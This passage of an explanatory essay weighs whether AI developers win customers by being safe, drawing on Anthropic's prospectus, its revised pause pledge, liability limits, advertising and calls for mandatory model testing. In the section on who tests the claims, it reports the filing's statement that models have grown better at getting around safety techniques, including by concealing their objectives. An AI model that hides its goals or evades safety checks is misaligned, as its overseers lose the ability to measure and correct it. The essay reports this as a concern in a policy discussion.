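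Anthropic also lost a very large customer through the dispute. In the prospectus it filed in October to sell shares to the public, the company warned that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, notes that the company also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. Companies list as many risks as they can in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show that business customers left.

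### Why growth does not show that safety sold

According to Kahn, Anthropic was heading in late 2025 for revenue of nearly $10 billion a year, more than ten times what it earned in 2024. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Claude's lead in programming could explain much of this. Kahn writes that Claude topped almost all public coding benchmarks until late 2025, and that Anthropic's tool for software developers greatly increased Claude's use. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, reported in June that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent on a demanding coding test, compared with 58.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Amazon, which has committed $8 billion to Anthropic, also offers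 Claude through the world's largest cloud service.

Customers pay more for Claude than for most competing models. Kahn attributes this to businesses' willingness to pay for even a slight advantage in accuracy, and he expects the price difference to shrink as other models catch up. If it shrank while Anthropic was still known as the safest developer, that would suggest the reputation had never been a large part of why customers paid more.

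Something like this may have happened in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent for the quarter. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to Claude being weaker relative to its rivals at the time. Users had disliked several releases, and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably changed less than its position on quality, so the slowdown suggests that sales follow capability. This is only one quarter, though, and Mowshowitz mentions other possible causes, including seasonal effects. Growth of 45 percent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

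To separate the appeal of safety from that of capability, researchers could ask purchasing managers to choose between imaginary models that differ in price, accuracy and resistance to misuse, then estimate from their choices how much they value each quality. If the managers were evenly split between a model that completes 80 percent of their tasks and one that completes 77 percent but is much harder to misuse, that would suggest they valued the extra protection at about three percentage points of performance. A developer could also repeat Cadillac's test by advertising safety in some markets and not in others.

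### Harms that customers do not bear

Competition works best on faults that customers notice. If a chatbot invents legal cases, the lawyers using it complain, and its developer has to fix the fault or lose them. Critics of the race to the top argue that it does much less to reduce dangers to people who aren't customers.

| Fault | Who is harmed | Pressure from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | The customer | Strong, once someone checks the work |
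| Revealing company secrets | The customer | Strong, but the leak may go unnoticed |
| Helping a hacker attack a hospital | Patients and the hospital | Weak |
| Helping someone make a biological weapon | Potentially anyone | Weak, and some users resent the safeguards |

Car safety equipment mostly protects the people inside the car, so a buyer who cared only about his own family still had a reason to pay for it. The most serious risks from AI are more like smog, which harms the public, so a customer who chooses a safer developer gets little of the benefit.

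Safety can conflict with what customers want. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it feared that hackers would use it, and it wanted people to have time to repair vulnerable software before a general release. Daniela Amodei said it was uncomfortable to tell customers about the delay, because they wanted the model. Much of the benefit went to people who were not Anthropic's customers and may never have heard of Mythos.

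Liability can give a company a reason to prevent harm to strangers, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. On average it prevents $1 billion in harm, so society should want it. But a company that could pay at most $50 billion in damages would save only $50 million on average, so it would lose money by adding the safeguard. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

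Anthropic has tried to deal with this through its legal form. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses a majority of the board. This structure gives directors more freedom to turn down profitable sales, but it doesn't make customers reward the company for doing so. Perrigo also doubted whether members of the public could sue if the board put safety second.

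Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing discusses harm to others mainly as a possible cost to Anthropic. He proposes a separate public statement of risks to workers and other outsiders. Such a statement might resemble the register of AI harms he runs, but his criticism is fair, because a prospectus covers what investors might lose and people who hold no shares need different information.

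### The weakened pledge

Anthropic had meant its promise to pause to cover dangers of this kind. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with one under which it would delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, Purnell called this one of the AI industry's most dramatic policy shifts yet.

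Under the new condition, the promise applies when waiting would hurt Anthropic least and lapses when a competitor is close. A carmaker that fits an airbag still has a car to sell, but an AI developer that pauses has nothing new to offer while its rivals release better models. Customers would have to value the promise very highly to make up for that, and Anthropic evidently did not expect them to. Its revenue kept growing fast after the change, so not many large customers can have been paying mainly for the old promise.

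Anthropic gives other reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. The US government had also turned against regulation, and no single company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

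These difficulties are real, but not all of them support the new condition. The original policy called for a pause if nobody could build adequate protection for a very dangerous model, however close competitors were. A better argument for the condition is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to careless ones. This is plausible, though every developer can say the same about its competitors.

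Anthropic kept the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in May 2025, and reported that their cost had been reasonable. It also promised to publish a plan with goals, grade its own progress toward them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The goals are not binding. The carmakers' 2016 pledge on automatic braking was not binding either, but its terms did not depend on which carmaker was ahead of its competitors.

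Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had warned in Perrigo's profile that voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". After the change, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had only themselves to blame for the race, because they had stalled efforts to turn their promises into law. His criticism is harsh on Anthropic, which had supported state laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, but those laws would not have required any developer to pause.

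### Whether talking about safety frightens people

Ford's critics in 1955 thought that talk of crashes would put people off cars altogether. Gioino (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*. By the 1930s airlines avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flights or maintenance work, because these might remind people of crashes. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s by promoting its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Gioino cites an aviation security expert who says the disaster convinced airlines to stop using the word "safe".

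Anthropic has taken the opposite approach. One of its television advertisements showed a burning house, facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had thought it was satire. Gioino accepts that warning about danger may reassure engineers and business buyers, but thinks it makes the public afraid of every AI company, including Anthropic. She cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good.

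Dario Amodei replied that people distrust AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. The polls can't settle the matter because they measure opinions about AI in general, and people may worry about losing their jobs whether or not a chief executive warns them. A fairer test would show Anthropic's advertisement to some people and an ordinary one to others, then ask both groups whether they would use Claude.

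Volvo's success with crash advertising is a poor guide to whether AI developers can win customers by being seen as safe, because Volvo's customers already knew that roads were dangerous and the company was selling protection. When Anthropic talks about the risks of AI, it is warning people about the kind of product it sells, as an airline would be if it advertised its safety. But airline passengers can assume that regulators ground unsafe carriers, so an airline would gain little from such advertising. AI buyers have less reason to assume that regulators stop unsafe developers, and some may want to know which developer is more careful.

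### Who tests the claims

An AI developer that publishes its model's failures is something like a carmaker that publishes its own crash tests. It gives buyers evidence and shows that it has looked for faults. But the company chooses the tests, and a developer that reports ten failures may look worse than one that never checked. Carmakers face less of this problem in the United States because the government and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety each put competing cars through the same crash tests.

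Several groups do similar work for AI, including independent organisations that run safety benchmarks and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. None of this gives buyers a rating as simple or as widely accepted as a crash-test score. Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, but none of its models required such a review at the time.

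A business can check some claims about an AI model for itself. Novo Nordisk compared many models before choosing Claude, and any company can count the mistakes a model makes when working with the company's documents. But a company can't easily check whether the model would help a skilled attacker make a weapon, or whether thieves could steal the model from its developer.

Even expert testers may find such dangers harder to check over time, whereas improvements to cars never made them harder to crash-test. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned.

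### The call for binding rules

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed safety rules that would not depend on customer demand. He compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A public agency or private testers under government inspection could run the tests, and the government could block any model that failed.

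The proposal went well beyond the disclosure laws that Anthropic had supported in 2025. Amodei said that earlier rules might have missed the real dangers because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take, but that Mythos had since made them clear.

Anthropic may want a rule so that its competitors have to bear the same testing costs. Testing is expensive and can delay a release, so a developer that does it voluntarily is at a disadvantage if customers don't reward it. A rule would also address the problem behind the weakened pledge, since the government could stop any developer, including Anthropic's rivals, from releasing a dangerous model.

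The other reading is that Anthropic wants an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already accused it in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or exaggerating threats to win rules that it was best placed to meet. If testing a model cost $20 million, that would be about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but a tenth of a newcomer's $200 million budget.

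Amodei rejected this charge in 2024, saying that much of what Anthropic advocated would not help large companies. Anthropic was fairly small then, so his reply is less convincing now that the company is one of the largest developers. The threshold for computing power would exempt small firms, but not a newcomer trying to build a model as powerful as Claude.

However, the proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, and Amodei made it while the company was in open conflict with that government. He asked for safeguards against political favouritism and wanted to limit the power to the four dangers, but even so, the proposal would be a considerable gamble for a company that cared only about keeping out competitors. A commercial advantage also does not make a rule bad. Sweden's 1966 belt rules suited Volvo, but they also removed worse belts from the market.
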